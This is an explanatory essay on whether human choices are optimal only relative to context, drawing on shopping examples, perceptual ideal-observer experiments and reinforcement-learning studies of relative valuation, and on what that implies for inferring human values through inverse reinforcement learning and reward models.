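# Whether human behaviour is optimal only relative to context, and what this means for inferring human values

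## What does it mean for behaviour to be optimal, and relative to what?

Behaviour is optimal when nothing else the person could have done would have served their goal better. Economists model markets by assuming that people come close to this. Psychologists use the idea to explain perception and memory, and AI researchers use it to infer people's values from their behaviour. Yet people often choose well among the options in front of them but choose inconsistently when the same or very similar options appear alongside different alternatives. Whether such behaviour counts as optimal, and what we can infer from it about the person's values, depend on the standard we judge it by.

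*The effect of relative thinking on firm strategy and market outcomes* (Azar, 2007) describes a shopper who wants a $50 telephone. The round trip to a nearby shop takes 20 minutes, while the trip to a remote shop takes 50 minutes but saves him $8. He makes the longer trip because 16% off seems a good saving. Later he wants a $500 camera, which another shop 50 minutes away sells for $20 less, but he buys it nearby because 4% hardly seems worth the drive. Each decision looks sensible alone, but in total he spends $542 and 70 minutes. If he had bought the phone nearby and made the longer trip for the camera, he would have spent the same 70 minutes and only $530.

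The long trip takes 30 extra minutes, so driving for the phone makes sense only if he values an hour of his time at $16 or less. Forgoing the camera saving makes sense only if he values an hour at $40 or more. Either valuation is plausible on its own, but no single value of his time can justify both choices.

People do report choosing like this. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator, and whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on the calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said they would go, but only 29% did when it cost $125 and the jacket was correspondingly cheaper. The replication project Many Labs 2 found a smaller gap, 49% against 32% among 7,228 people, according to FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an online record of attempts to repeat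 the 1981 work. Li and Feldman's *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* kept the original $5 saving and found few people willing to drive in either version (11% and 7%). Chambers (2025) accepted that replication for a peer-review platform in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, and one of the published reviews offers the plausible explanation that a 20-minute drive now costs at least $5.

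In Azar's research, people wanted a larger saving on a more expensive good, but the saving grew more slowly than the price. He asked American consumers how much they would have to save to justify spending 20 extra minutes. *Dollars and Sense*, an article about his work from the university supporters' group Americans for BGU, reports average answers of $3.75 for a $10 pen and $277.83 for a $30,000 car. The car costs 3,000 times as much as the pen, but the required saving is about 74 times as large. That is closer to a square root than to a fixed percentage, which matches an earlier experiment of Azar's with nine different prices.

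There is less evidence from real purchases. When Azar varied the price of a bagel and kept the extra charge for cream cheese at 20 cents, customers behaved the same way at both prices. But he also notes that prices for the same good vary more between shops when the good is expensive, as one would expect if buyers of expensive goods don't bother to look for a lower price. So the pattern is well supported in hypothetical questions, provided the saving is worth a drive at all, but less certain in real purchases.

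### What "optimal" leaves open

We can judge whether the shopper's behaviour is optimal only after specifying a goal, a body of information, a set of resources and a range of situations. Most disputes about human rationality arise because people specify these four things differently.

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, show that even in a simple visual test, an answer that is poor by the experimenter's goal can be excellent by the participant's. The experimenter may assume that people want the lowest average loss, but a participant might reasonably prefer to limit the worst loss, finish quickly, save energy or escape boredom.

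Whether behaviour is optimal also depends on what information we judge it against. Suppose a participant shuts her eyes and answers at random. If "optimal" means making the best use of the information one has, she is optimal, since no answer is better than any other with her eyes shut. Most people would say that she ought to have looked, but that requires a further judgement about what was under her control. We must also decide what resources to assume, such as how much calculation to demand of a person in a shop, and what range of situations to consider. The shopper, for example, looks fine over one afternoon but $12 worse off over two.

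A claim that behaviour is optimal becomes empty if the person making it may choose, after seeing the data, what the behaviour is optimal relative to. Rahnev and Denison cite a statistical theorem to this effect. For any fixed costs of error and quality of evidence, practically any decision rule is the best one under some set of prior expectations. (The exceptions are rules that some other rule matches or beats in every situation.) They conclude that general statements about the optimality of human perception are meaningless. This seems right as a point about definition, though they still find comparison with an optimum very useful within a specific model. Experiments are needed to determine how close people come to such calculated benchmarks, or ideal observers, in particular tasks.

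### Four standards

Under the strictest standard in common use, here called the *full-information standard*, behaviour is optimal if it is the best act for a person with one fixed goal, all the relevant facts and unlimited power to calculate. When outcomes depend on chance, this person knows the probabilities, and the best act is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a recent paper on theories of decision, describes this standard as an idealisation that neglects the limits of real minds.

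Anyone who meets this standard will be *globally consistent*, meaning that one ranking or value scale describes their choices across all contexts. But someone can be globally consistent without meeting the standard. For example, a man who values his time at a cent an hour in every context may be wrong about what his time is worth to him. The telephone and camera purchases are not even globally consistent, so we know they fail the standard without knowing what the shopper's time is really worth.

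An *ecological standard* instead measures how well a way of thinking performs on average in the environment that shaped it. The psychologist John Anderson based a research programme called rational analysis on this idea. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* describes the programme as treating cognition as a set of optimal solutions to problems of adaptation. The standard example is memory. *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory* explains that storage is limited, so a memory system has to predict which information will be needed. Forgetting a telephone number that one has not used for ten years is therefore sound policy, even if one happens to need it tomorrow.

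The shopper may be following a good bet of this kind. Azar points out that people buy cheap goods more often than expensive ones, so finding the cheapest shop for a $5 item saves money repeatedly, while finding it for a $200 item may save money only once. More expensive suppliers are also sometimes better, and a mechanic's extra skill matters more on a $2,000 repair than on a $50 one. Where such cases are common, attending to percentages works rather well. It fails when the shopper is deciding whether to make a single trip to a shop already known to sell the identical item for less. The habit could therefore meet the ecological standard even though this use of it fails the full-information one. This conclusion is provisional, because Azar offers only a possible explanation and does not measure how often the habit works.

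He adds that it would be better, at least if thinking took no time or effort, to count the absolute saving plus any future savings the search will bring. But thinking takes both, and the *resource-rational standard* is the best that a creature can do with limited time, memory and neural precision. *Rational inattention in mice* starts from a physical limit, which is that an organism has only so much metabolic energy and so must choose on the basis of imprecise perceptions. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* models a decision-maker who begins with a habitual way of acting and puts effort into searching for something better. The result ranges from pure habit, when no effort is available, to the full-information optimum, when effort is unlimited. In between, choice has an element of chance, and a resource-rational person will sometimes take the worse option.

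This standard is appealing because it is fair. *The intersection between Descriptivism and Meliorism in reasoning research* repeats a well-known complaint that it is perverse to fault people for not using a strategy that needs "a brain the size of a blimp". Whether the standard excuses the shopper depends on how much effort consistency would take. Subtracting one price from another is easy, but it might be hard to remember, at the camera counter, how he traded minutes against dollars over the phone some months earlier, and to do so for every purchase he makes. If that effort outweighs the money it would save, his inconsistency is resource-rational, but nobody can tell without measuring the effort. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* raises a theoretical objection to the whole approach, offering a proof that finding the best mechanism within such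 limits is itself an intractable problem. The approach therefore avoids assuming that the mind solves an intractable problem only by assuming that evolution did.

The *local standard* narrows the range of situations to a single context. The *context* of a choice is everything that surrounds it without changing what the options are: the other options, recent experience, the framing. A choice is *locally optimal* if it is best, or nearly best, by the standard of one context alone. Both of the shopper's choices meet this standard. Driving for the phone is best for someone whose hour is worth less than $16, and staying near home for the camera is best for someone whose hour is worth more than $40. The local standard does not require both to be true of the same person.

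This standard is a very weak test of a single choice, because nearly any choice passes unless it is worse than another option in every respect. The test is somewhat stricter when one context contains many choices that have to be consistent with each other. For example, someone who would drive half an hour to save $8 on a phone should also drive that far to save $10 on it, and should not refuse a shorter drive for the same saving.

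In *Local Choices*, Vlaev (2018) claims that people are locally rational: they reason and choose coherently within a context, and their choices are often consistent there but unstable between contexts. He traces much of the instability to people's inability to represent absolute magnitudes, including the magnitude of value.

*A Model of Relative Thinking*, by Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, offers a rival account of the same behaviour that keeps more of the traditional picture. They propose that a fixed difference looks smaller beside larger ones, so the set of options distorts a person's preferences, but that the person still has an intrinsic utility, which limits the distortion. Vlaev takes the more radical view that the underlying values are undefined, rather than hidden or noisy. The shopper's two purchases fit both accounts, but the difference matters greatly for inferring his values,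 because an hour of his time has a true price to recover if Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein are right and may have none if Vlaev is.

### From behaviour to values

Judging whether behaviour is optimal requires a known goal, whereas inferring values means observing behaviour and working out the unknown goal. In machine learning, a *reward function* is a numerical description of how good each outcome is for an agent. The shopper's might score money and time saved. ("Reward" here doesn't imply pleasure or a prize.) A *policy* is the rule, or the set of choice probabilities, by which the agent acts in each situation. The shopper's policy is to drive for the phone but buy the camera nearby. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) adds a third term, the *planner*, for the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner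 includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a machine learns a policy that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes the general approach as inverting a model of rational choice, which means specifying how a rational person with given preferences would act, then searching for the preferences that best explain the observed behaviour.

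A *reward model* is trained on human judgements to score outcomes or answers, and its scores are then used as the reward for training another system. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued for this approach because it separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. This matters for optimality because a person who teaches by demonstration must do the task nearly as well as possible, whereas a person who rates results need only recognise a good one, which is easier for many tasks. But rating is also behaviour produced by a planner, and a rater who judges savings by percentage will teach the reward model to do the same.

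Either way, the method needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they value. Suppose a program has watched the shopper for years and learned his policy exactly. It can already predict every purchase, so watching him further will teach it nothing, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* points out. Yet several accounts of what he values still fit his behaviour. He might value money and time at a steady rate but misjudge savings by looking at percentages. He might instead love a bargain for its own sake and pursue large percentage discounts without error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) raises the possibility that he wants the opposite of what he seems to want and consistently acts against his own values. This account predicts his purchases equally well, so we have to reject it by common sense rather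 than by observing what he buys.

Most methods handle this by assuming that people choose nearly optimally and make random mistakes. A program that is given equal numbers of the shopper's two kinds of purchase, and allows for random mistakes of a fixed size, will estimate that he values an hour at $28, midway between $16 and $40. At $28 an hour, both of his actual choices were mistakes. Another thousand purchases like these would only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate, because he makes the same apparent mistakes each time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* points out that human departures from optimality are systematic, and proposes inferring biases along with preferences.

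What a shopping assistant should do to serve his values depends on which of the believable accounts is correct. If he loves bargains, it should send him across town for the phone, but if he misjudges, it should send him for the camera instead and save him the $12.

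## How close to optimal are human perception and inference?

To infer the shopper's values from his purchases, a program has to assume how close people come to the best choice. His purchases can't show how close he comes, because nobody has an independent record of what his time is worth to him. Perception is easier to check. A line on a screen tilts left or right whatever the viewer wants, so an experimenter can count the viewer's mistakes and compare them with the number an ideal observer would make. The ideal observer makes mistakes too, because its information is noisy, but no other way of using that information would lead to fewer mistakes on average.

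### How an ideal observer decides

*Environmental dynamics shape perceptual decision bias* (Charlton, Młynarski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the calculation with a forager looking for ripe bananas. Bananas in sunny groves are ripe more often than those in shady ones, and in poor light many are hard to judge by colour. Suppose that 70% of the bananas in a sunny grove are ripe. This is the forager's *prior*, the probability she gives to a banana being ripe before she looks at it. She then glimpses a greenish-yellow banana. The *likelihood* is how probable this glimpse would be if the banana were ripe, and how probable if it were not. Suppose unripe bananas look this way twice as often as ripe ones. Multiplying prior by relative likelihood gives 70 × 1 for ripe and 30 × 2 for unripe, so the *posterior*, the updated probability that the banana is ripe, is 70/130, or about 54%.

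Whether she should pick the banana also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If picking an unripe banana is exactly as bad as leaving a ripe one, she should pick it, but if picking an unripe one is twice as bad, she should leave it, because a 46% chance of the larger loss outweighs a 54% chance of the smaller one.

In a shady grove, where only 30% of the bananas are ripe, the same glimpse gives odds of 30 to 140 that the banana is ripe, or a probability of about 18%. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should leave it. She is right to make opposite decisions about the same colour in the two groves, and both decisions follow from one rule and one set of beliefs. So a judgement is not irrational just because it changes with its context. Whether it is irrational depends on whether the context carries information about the question.

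An experimenter comparing a real person with an ideal observer must specify all of these quantities. According to Rahnev and Denison, experimenters usually assume that noise enters only when the senses register the stimulus, and that it follows a bell curve. They also assume that the participant adopts the experimenter's own probabilities and costs and applies the best decision rule to them. A participant who believes that lines tilt left more often than they do will therefore look suboptimal, even if she reasons perfectly from that belief.

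### Combining sight and touch

The standard evidence that people approach this benchmark comes from tasks in which two senses provide information about the same thing. Suppose someone judges the height of a small block by looking at it while feeling it. Her visual estimates scatter around the true height with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, and her estimates by touch with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres. The ideal observer averages the two estimates, weighting each in proportion to its reliability, defined as one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Sight has a reliability of 1/4 and touch 1/16, so the weights are 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch. If the block looks 50 millimetres high and feels 55, the best estimate is 51.

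Reliabilities add up when someone uses both senses. Here they come to 5/16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of √(16/5), or about 1.79 millimetres. This is better than either sense alone. A plain average, with weights of 0.5 each, would have a standard deviation of about 2.24, which is worse than ignoring touch altogether. (The calculation assumes that neither sense errs systematically, that their errors are independent, and that both concern the same block.)

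The gain over sight alone is small, from 2 to 1.79, so a person who never used touch would do nearly as well as the ideal observer. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change how reliable a sense is and see whether people change the weight they give it. In 2002, Ernst and Banks measured how precisely people judged an object's height by sight alone and by touch alone, then let them use both while making the visual image progressively noisier. People shifted their reliance from sight to touch much as the calculation predicted.

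In 2004, Körding and Wolpert found a similar pattern in movement. People reached for a target without seeing their hand. Partway through, a display briefly showed the hand's position, shifted by an amount that varied around a fixed average. The blurrier this glimpse, the more people relied on the average shift they had learned, which is how a prior should work. Rahnev and Denison, who are sceptical of claims of optimality, list both studies among the prominent examples of nearly optimal behaviour.

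*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (Stengård and van den Berg, 2019) cites many other experiments confirming that people give more weight to the more reliable cue. These experiments tested sight combined with hearing or with the sense of where one's limbs are, as well as pairs of visual cues to depth and slant. But the paper also cites many experiments in which people gave one of the senses too much weight. The evidence that people use exactly the right weights is therefore mixed, although there is strong evidence that they take reliability into account.

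### Where people fall short

Rahnev and Denison reviewed the evidence against optimality and found shortfalls in nearly every kind of perceptual task. They group the findings into eight classes. For example, people set the threshold for choosing between answers in the wrong place, let it drift, and fail to adjust it properly when circumstances change. They also balance speed and accuracy poorly, report too much or too little confidence, and give cues the wrong weights.

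Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment gives a simple example. Seventeen people judged whether a patch of stripes, called a grating, tilted clockwise or counterclockwise, 480 times on each of four days. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person favoured one answer by more than chance would explain, and these biases tended to persist from one day to the next. The group average can still look optimal, because clockwise and counterclockwise biases cancel out.

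Such a leaning could have several causes. A person might give the same answer whenever her attention wanders. Her visual system might register one tilt less precisely than the other, in which case even the best decision rule would produce lopsided answers. In tasks where people report whether a faint signal is present, some may avoid saying "yes" because a false alarm feels like a lie. They would be acting on a value, but an experimenter who assumes they only want to be correct would record it as a mistake.

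Rahnev and Denison think it unhelpful to call behaviour either optimal or suboptimal, partly because the label does not distinguish between different causes of the behaviour. They want researchers to build models that specify the participant's noise, beliefs, costs and decision rule, and to test them across many tasks. Such models would also be useful for inferring values, because they have to separate what people want from what they get wrong.

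Some of the published commentaries defended optimality as a tool. Geurts and colleagues argued that it is critical for testing hypotheses about what problem the brain is solving. This is a good reason to keep calculating the optimum, but Rahnev and Denison can accept it, since they object only to treating the comparison between behaviour and the optimum as the main result. Shimansky and Dounskaia argued that the need to limit neural effort can explain apparent shortfalls. That explanation is legitimate by the resource-rational standard, provided someone measures the effort independently.

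### How much of the shortfall is bad reasoning?

A person's judgments can be suboptimal because she applies the wrong rule or applies the right rule imprecisely. Stengård and van den Berg designed an experiment to distinguish these causes. Thirty people looked at four tilted ellipses and reported whether one was a target. On average, targets tilted clockwise and the other ellipses tilted equally far counterclockwise. In the 67-millisecond displays, some ellipses were long and thin, which made their tilt easy to see, and others were rounder. In other conditions, all four were very thin and stayed on the screen until the person answered.

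The ideal observer calculates how strongly each ellipse's apparent tilt favours a target, taking into account the visual noise for that ellipse. For one participant in the simplest version of the task, the targets tilted 5 degrees clockwise, and the visual noise had a standard deviation of 2 degrees for thin ellipses and 5.5 degrees for rounder ones. An apparent tilt of 2 degrees clockwise then favours a target by about 148 to 1 if the ellipse is thin, but only by about 2 to 1 if it is rounder. The ideal observer averages these ratios over the four ellipses and reports a target if the average exceeds 1.

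Across all conditions, people's sensitivity (how well they distinguished displays with a target from displays without one) was 18.1% below that of an ideal observer with equally noisy vision. Stengård and van den Berg compared 14 models of how people decided. In the model that best explained decisions about the brief displays, the observer uses the ideal formula but makes errors in calculating it. This "imperfect Bayesian" model fit clearly better than one without calculation errors, and better than simpler rules, such as reporting a target whenever the tilt of the most clockwise ellipse passes some threshold.

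When the ellipses stayed on the screen, an error-prone version of that threshold rule did just as well as the imperfect Bayesian rule, as expected, since the two give almost the same answers when all the ellipses are equally clear. The evidence that people reason in the ideal way therefore comes mainly from the brief displays, where thin and round ellipses appeared together and a good observer had to treat them differently.

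The estimated shortfall depends on how much freedom the model has. Stengård and van den Berg limited how much visual noise and how many lapses of attention their Bayesian models could assume. When they removed those limits, the estimated shortfall dropped from 18.1% to 11.7% because the models attributed more mistakes to lapses. The average estimated lapse rate rose from 3.7% to 13.7% of trials, and for some people it exceeded half, which is hard to believe. An ideal-observer model with enough adjustable parameters can therefore misattribute errors caused by poor decisions to visual noise or inattention, which may partly explain some earlier reports of near-optimal performance.

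They also estimated how much performance people lost through noisy vision and how much through imprecise calculation. Imprecise calculation accounted for about 27% of the loss with brief displays and about 93% when people could look for as long as they liked. Looking longer removes most of the visual noise, but people still have to combine the evidence.

Shivkumar, Cappelloni and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring sources of suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, show why it takes a special design to separate the effects of noisy senses from those of rough calculation. In the classic task, where people say which side of a boundary a stimulus falls on, both produce the same pattern of answers. They can be distinguished in a task where people judge sounds while seeing irrelevant visual cues, because the observer must then work out whether the sights and sounds have the same source. Longer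 stimuli improved both the sensory information and the calculation.

Task difficulty may explain much of the difference between this evidence and the results on sight and touch. Stengård and van den Berg point out that calculation errors don't seem to matter in the classic two-cue tasks, where a weighted sum of two numbers is enough. Their own task has four cues and a formula that no weighted sum can reproduce. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments in which people chose among several alternatives instead of two. Most of the information their senses had registered did not reach the stage at which they decided. Real situations usually offer more than two possibilities, so two-choice tasks may overstate how close to optimal people are.

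### Context that the experimenter leaves out

All these estimates rely on the experimenter having described the task correctly. In *How did that individual make that perceptual decision?*, a commentary on Rahnev and Denison, Booth (2018) objects that participants also use instructions, social signals and memories of earlier trials, and that a calculation which ignores these can produce "an illusory suboptimality". For example, Booth holds that someone asked to compare a test stimulus with a standard compares both with her memory of similar stimuli, so the standard becomes part of the context.

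However, Booth thinks that whether people are optimal is irrelevant to how perception works, so he is not defending optimality. His objection can be used to excuse nearly any mistake unless somebody tests which context a person was using. He suggests ways to do this, such as telling people that some trials check whether they can correctly report that nothing is there. If they had been cautious because they worried about giving a false report, the new instructions should change their answers.

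People in experiments tend to repeat their last answer, even when each trial is independent of the one before. Rahnev and Denison count this as suboptimal, while a commentary by Cicchini and Burr is titled *Serial effects are optimal*. One argument for that view is that the world outside the laboratory is often stable from one moment to the next, so what was true a second ago is good evidence about what is true now. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* adds that the boundary between two categories may move. Feedback on decisions near the boundary is then the most informative, so it is reasonable to respond to it.

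If this is right, people should repeat their answers more when successive stimuli tend to be alike. *Perceptual confirmation bias and decision bias underlie adaptation to sequential regularities* reports two studies, with 120 and 71 participants, that found this. In such sequences, people leaned further towards both the previous stimulus and their previous answer. This is good evidence that the habit responds to the environment, but it does not show that people repeat themselves the right amount, or that they stop when repetition is useless.

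*Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* pooled 66 studies with 4,317 participants and found that people alternate between periods of higher and lower sensitivity to the stimulus. An ideal observer facing a series of independent trials would have no reason to do this.

### When contexts switch

Charlton and colleagues tested twelve people in a laboratory version of the banana groves, which lets us compare their use of context with a calculated optimum. Participants judged whether a drifting grating tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from vertical. In one context the correct answer was clockwise 70% of the time, in another 30%, and in a third 50%. The colour of a mark at the centre of the screen indicated the context. It was always correct for half the participants and correct 80% of the time for the others. Nobody told them what the colours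 meant, so they had to learn it during training.

The context changed on about 6% of trials during training and about 42% during the test. An ideal observer that is unsure what the colour indicates will combine the colour with its belief about the previous trial's context. If contexts rarely change, it will be more confident about the context after several trials in the same one than just after a switch, and so rely more on that context's prior. It should also rely more on the prior when the grating is faint, as the forager does at dusk.

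People's behaviour broadly matched this. Charlton and colleagues measured how far the context shifted the tilt a person judged vertical, and divided that shift by the person's uncertainty about tilt. At the end of training, the median ratio was 1.08 for people with the fully reliable colour and 0.26 for those with the less reliable one. Once the contexts began switching rapidly, the medians fell to 0.31 and roughly zero. Among people with the fully reliable colour, the shift was generally larger for faint gratings and grew with more trials in the same context.

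However, people did not rely on the context by the optimal amount. An observer who knew that the colour was always right could ignore previous trials, and so would rely on the context just as much when it switched often. The people in that group relied on it much less. When the colour was right 80% of the time, an optimal observer would still have relied on the context somewhat during rapid switching, but the group showed no consistent reliance on it. Charlton and colleagues suggest that people behaved as though the colour were less trustworthy than it was, perhaps because they sometimes forgot which colour went with which tilts.

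It is hard to say how serious this mistake was. The participants had to work out the colour code, though they typically had over 2,000 practice trials to do so. Learning it would also have improved their accuracy only slightly. In a simulation of the task, an ideal observer that ignored the contexts was right 61.5% of the time, and one that knew about them did only about one percentage point better. The experiment also had only six people in each group, and its stable phase always came first, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of rapid switching from the effect of practice. The shift's growth within a run of trials is better evidence that people tracked the context, but modelling that growth improved predictions for only seven of the twelve participants.

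### When context distorts

In the banana groves, context gives the forager information about the banana, but other effects of context in perception look more like the shopper's treatment of the $8 and $20 savings. *Do humans make good decisions?* (Summerfield and Tsetsos, 2015) contrasts perceptual judgement, which often approaches the ideal observer, with economic choice, where people contradict themselves and reverse their preferences according to the local context. It argues that this contrast understates the role of the environment. Both kinds of decision approach the optimum in stable environments, but when visual information varies a lot or changes quickly, perceptual judgements depend on context in the same way as economic choices.

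In *Adaptive gain control during human perceptual choice* (2014), Cheadle, Wyart and colleagues showed people eight tilted patterns in two seconds and asked whether, on average, the patterns lay closer to the horizontal and vertical axes or to the diagonals. The order of the patterns doesn't affect their average, so an ideal observer would weight them equally. But people gave more weight to later patterns, and to patterns that agreed with the one just before, so the same eight patterns in a different order could lead to a different answer. The researchers also found signs of the effect in pupil size and brain scans, which suggests that it is more than a habit of pressing one button.

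They explain it by *gain control*, a rapid adjustment of sensitivity towards whatever has been typical so far. *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* describes a similar effect in earlier work where people judged the average colour of a group of items. Purple items had less than their share of influence when the colours ranged from red to purple, but more than their share when the colours ranged from red to blue, so that purple was in the middle and more common.

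Giving less weight to unusual items falls short of the ideal observer's standard, but it may still be the best strategy available to a limited brain. Stengård and van den Berg note that people whose calculations are noisy often perform better for doing this, although their simulations showed no such benefit in the ellipse task. Summerfield and Tsetsos explain the pattern by efficient coding, in which the brain uses its limited range of neural responses to distinguish the values most likely to occur.

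Li, Michael and colleagues (2018), in *Gain control explains the effect of distraction*, extend the comparison with economic choice by using one gain-control model for both the tilt illusion and decoy effects. In the tilt illusion, surrounding lines change how tilted a central line looks, and in decoy effects, an extra option changes how people choose between the original two. The shared model makes a common cause more plausible, though different mechanisms can follow the same equation.

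The division between stable and variable environments does not fit all the evidence. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed sessions of a simple task with only two stimuli, and most showed a bias. Stengård and van den Berg made the tilts of their ellipses more variable in some conditions than in others, and found no sign that this increased the shortfall from optimal performance. In Charlton and colleagues' experiment, the context switched constantly, yet people mostly adjusted in the direction an ideal observer would. The difficulty of the calculation and whether the context is informative seem to matter at least as much as how variable the environment is.

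How well people use information may also depend on the form in which they get it. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* contrasts perceptual tasks, where people use prior probabilities nearly optimally, with guessing a person's occupation from a description, where they rely on the description and neglect how common each occupation is. So we can't assume that someone who weighs sight against touch well will weigh evidence equally well when it comes in words.

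Even in perception, people are not quite locally optimal. Within a single, unchanging task, they favour one answer and make errors of calculation, though they often come close to optimal when the calculation is easy. When the context changes, a globally consistent observer would also change some of their answers in the same way, because the context provides relevant information. Other changes are distortions, such as giving a pattern extra weight because it follows a similar one. Experimenters can separate the two because they chose the patterns' tilts and can calculate how much the context should matter. Nobody has done this for a shopper who changes his mind between two telephones when a third is added. He may have learned something about the first two from the third, or the third may only have changed how they look in comparison.

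## How much do people's valuations depend on the options around them?

An experimenter can avoid the problem of the shopper's unknown values by inventing options that people care about only for the money they pay, such as an abstract symbol that wins a euro three times in four. A person who wants more money should prefer whichever symbol pays more on average, whatever other symbols she saw beside it when she learned about it. If she prefers a symbol that pays less, the symbols she saw beside it while learning have affected her valuation, or at least her choice.

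### Symbols learned in pairs

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) based an experiment on this idea in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*. Sixty people saw abstract symbols on a screen in fixed pairs and picked one symbol each time. A win was worth €1 in one pair and 10 cents in another. The better symbol in each pair won 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, and otherwise they paid nothing. Two further pairs worked the same way with losses of €1 or 10 cents, and there the better symbol lost only 25% of the time. Nobody told the participants the odds, or that the pairs were fixed. They saw each pair 20 times, in mixed order, then repeated the task with new symbols.

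People then took a *transfer test*, in which they compared symbols from different pairs for the first time. They saw each of the 28 possible pairings of the second session's eight symbols four times, and had to say which symbol had the higher value. They had not known the test was coming, and they got no feedback. The experimenters asked them to choose as if money were at stake, though none was.

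During learning, people favoured the better symbol of each pair, and did so only slightly more often when €1 was at stake than when 10 cents was. They did worse in the transfer test. The better 10-cent symbol pays 7.5 cents per choice on average and the worse €1 symbol pays 25 cents, yet people chose the 10-cent symbol on 71% of its appearances and the €1 symbol on only 41%. These rates are averages over all the pairings in which each symbol appeared, not just pairings of these two, but Bavard and colleagues report that people also preferred the 10-cent symbol when the two were paired directly. Had the choices been for money, each choice of the 10-cent symbol over the €1 one would have lost them 17.5 cents on average, more than twice what the 10-cent symbol pays.

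In a later study by the same group, 800 people learned about symbols that paid 10 points or 1 point. Molinaro and Collins (2023) summarise the results in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. When a symbol worth 2.5 points on average was paired directly with one worth 0.75, people chose the better-paying one only 42% of the time, because it had been the worse option in its original pair. This figure may understate the initial bias, because some versions of the study gave feedback during the test, which let people correct themselves. Even so, 42% is much closer to indifference than one might infer from the 71% and 41%.

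### A mixture of relative and absolute value

To find out what people had learned, Bavard and colleagues fitted several models to their choices. In each model, a person keeps a running value for every symbol and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome. The models differ in how they score the outcome. The absolute model uses the amount in euros. The relative model scores the better of a pair's two possible outcomes as 1 and the worse as 0, whatever the amounts. Winning 10 cents then counts for as much as winning €1, and so does losing nothing when the alternative was a loss. A third model mixes the two:

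score = *w* × (relative outcome) + (1 − *w*) × (amount in euros)

The table shows the values that a person would end up with after enough practice, if her weight *w* were 0.5.

| Symbol | Average payoff (€) | Purely relative value | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wins €1, 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wins 10 cents, 75% | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
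| Wins 10 cents, 25% | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Loses 10 cents, 25% | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Loses 10 cents, 75% | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Loses €1, 25% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Loses €1, 75% | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The mixture ranks the better 10-cent symbol above the worse €1 symbol, and would do so for any weight above about 0.26. More strangely, it gives equal value to a symbol that loses 25 cents on average and one that wins 25 cents.

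The mixed model fitted people's choices best overall, with an average weight of 0.50. The weight depends on the units used for the amounts, so this doesn't quite mean that half of a symbol's value is relative. The purely relative model predicted no difference between the €1 and 10-cent pairs during learning, and the absolute model predicted far too large a difference. Both of these models also failed in the transfer test.

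This bias seems to grow with practice, so carelessness probably doesn't explain it. The absolute model predicted choices better in the first half of a learning session, and the relative model did in the second half. The average weight was 0.34 in a first experiment, where 20 people saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, and 0.58 in a second, where 40 people saw both outcomes on half the trials. People who noticed that the pairs were fixed tended to have higher weights, although this explained only about a tenth of the variation between people. People with higher weights learned the 10-cent pairs better but did worse in the transfer test, so their behaviour was closer to locally optimal and further from globally consistent.

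A simpler explanation of the 10-cent result is that €1 may not feel ten times as good as 10 cents. If it feels less than three times as good, then a 75% chance of 10 cents is better than a 25% chance of €1, and someone who prefers it may be globally consistent. Bavard and colleagues tested a model of this kind, which fitted slightly better than the mixture in the first experiment and clearly worse in the second.

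Diminishing value cannot explain why anyone would prefer a symbol that loses money to one that wins it. Bavard and colleagues say that people also did this, favouring the better 10-cent loss symbol over the worse 10-cent win symbol, but the order in which they give the two choice rates (42% and 56%) contradicts this claim. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Gold and colleagues with 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. Molinaro and Collins report that when participants chose between a symbol that won money on average and one that lost money, they picked the winning symbol only 40% of the time if it had been the worse of its pair and the losing symbol had been the better of its pair.

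### When every prize is the same

Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, made every prize the same size so that the results would not depend on how people value different amounts. The symbols differed only in how often they won, and people saw the outcomes of both symbols after each choice. In an experiment with 21 people, the symbols in one pair won 60% and 10% of the time, and those in the other won 80% and 70%. When people then chose between the 60% and 80% symbols, they tended to prefer the 60% one. It had won 50 percentage points more often than its original partner, while the 80% symbol had won only 10 points more often than its own.

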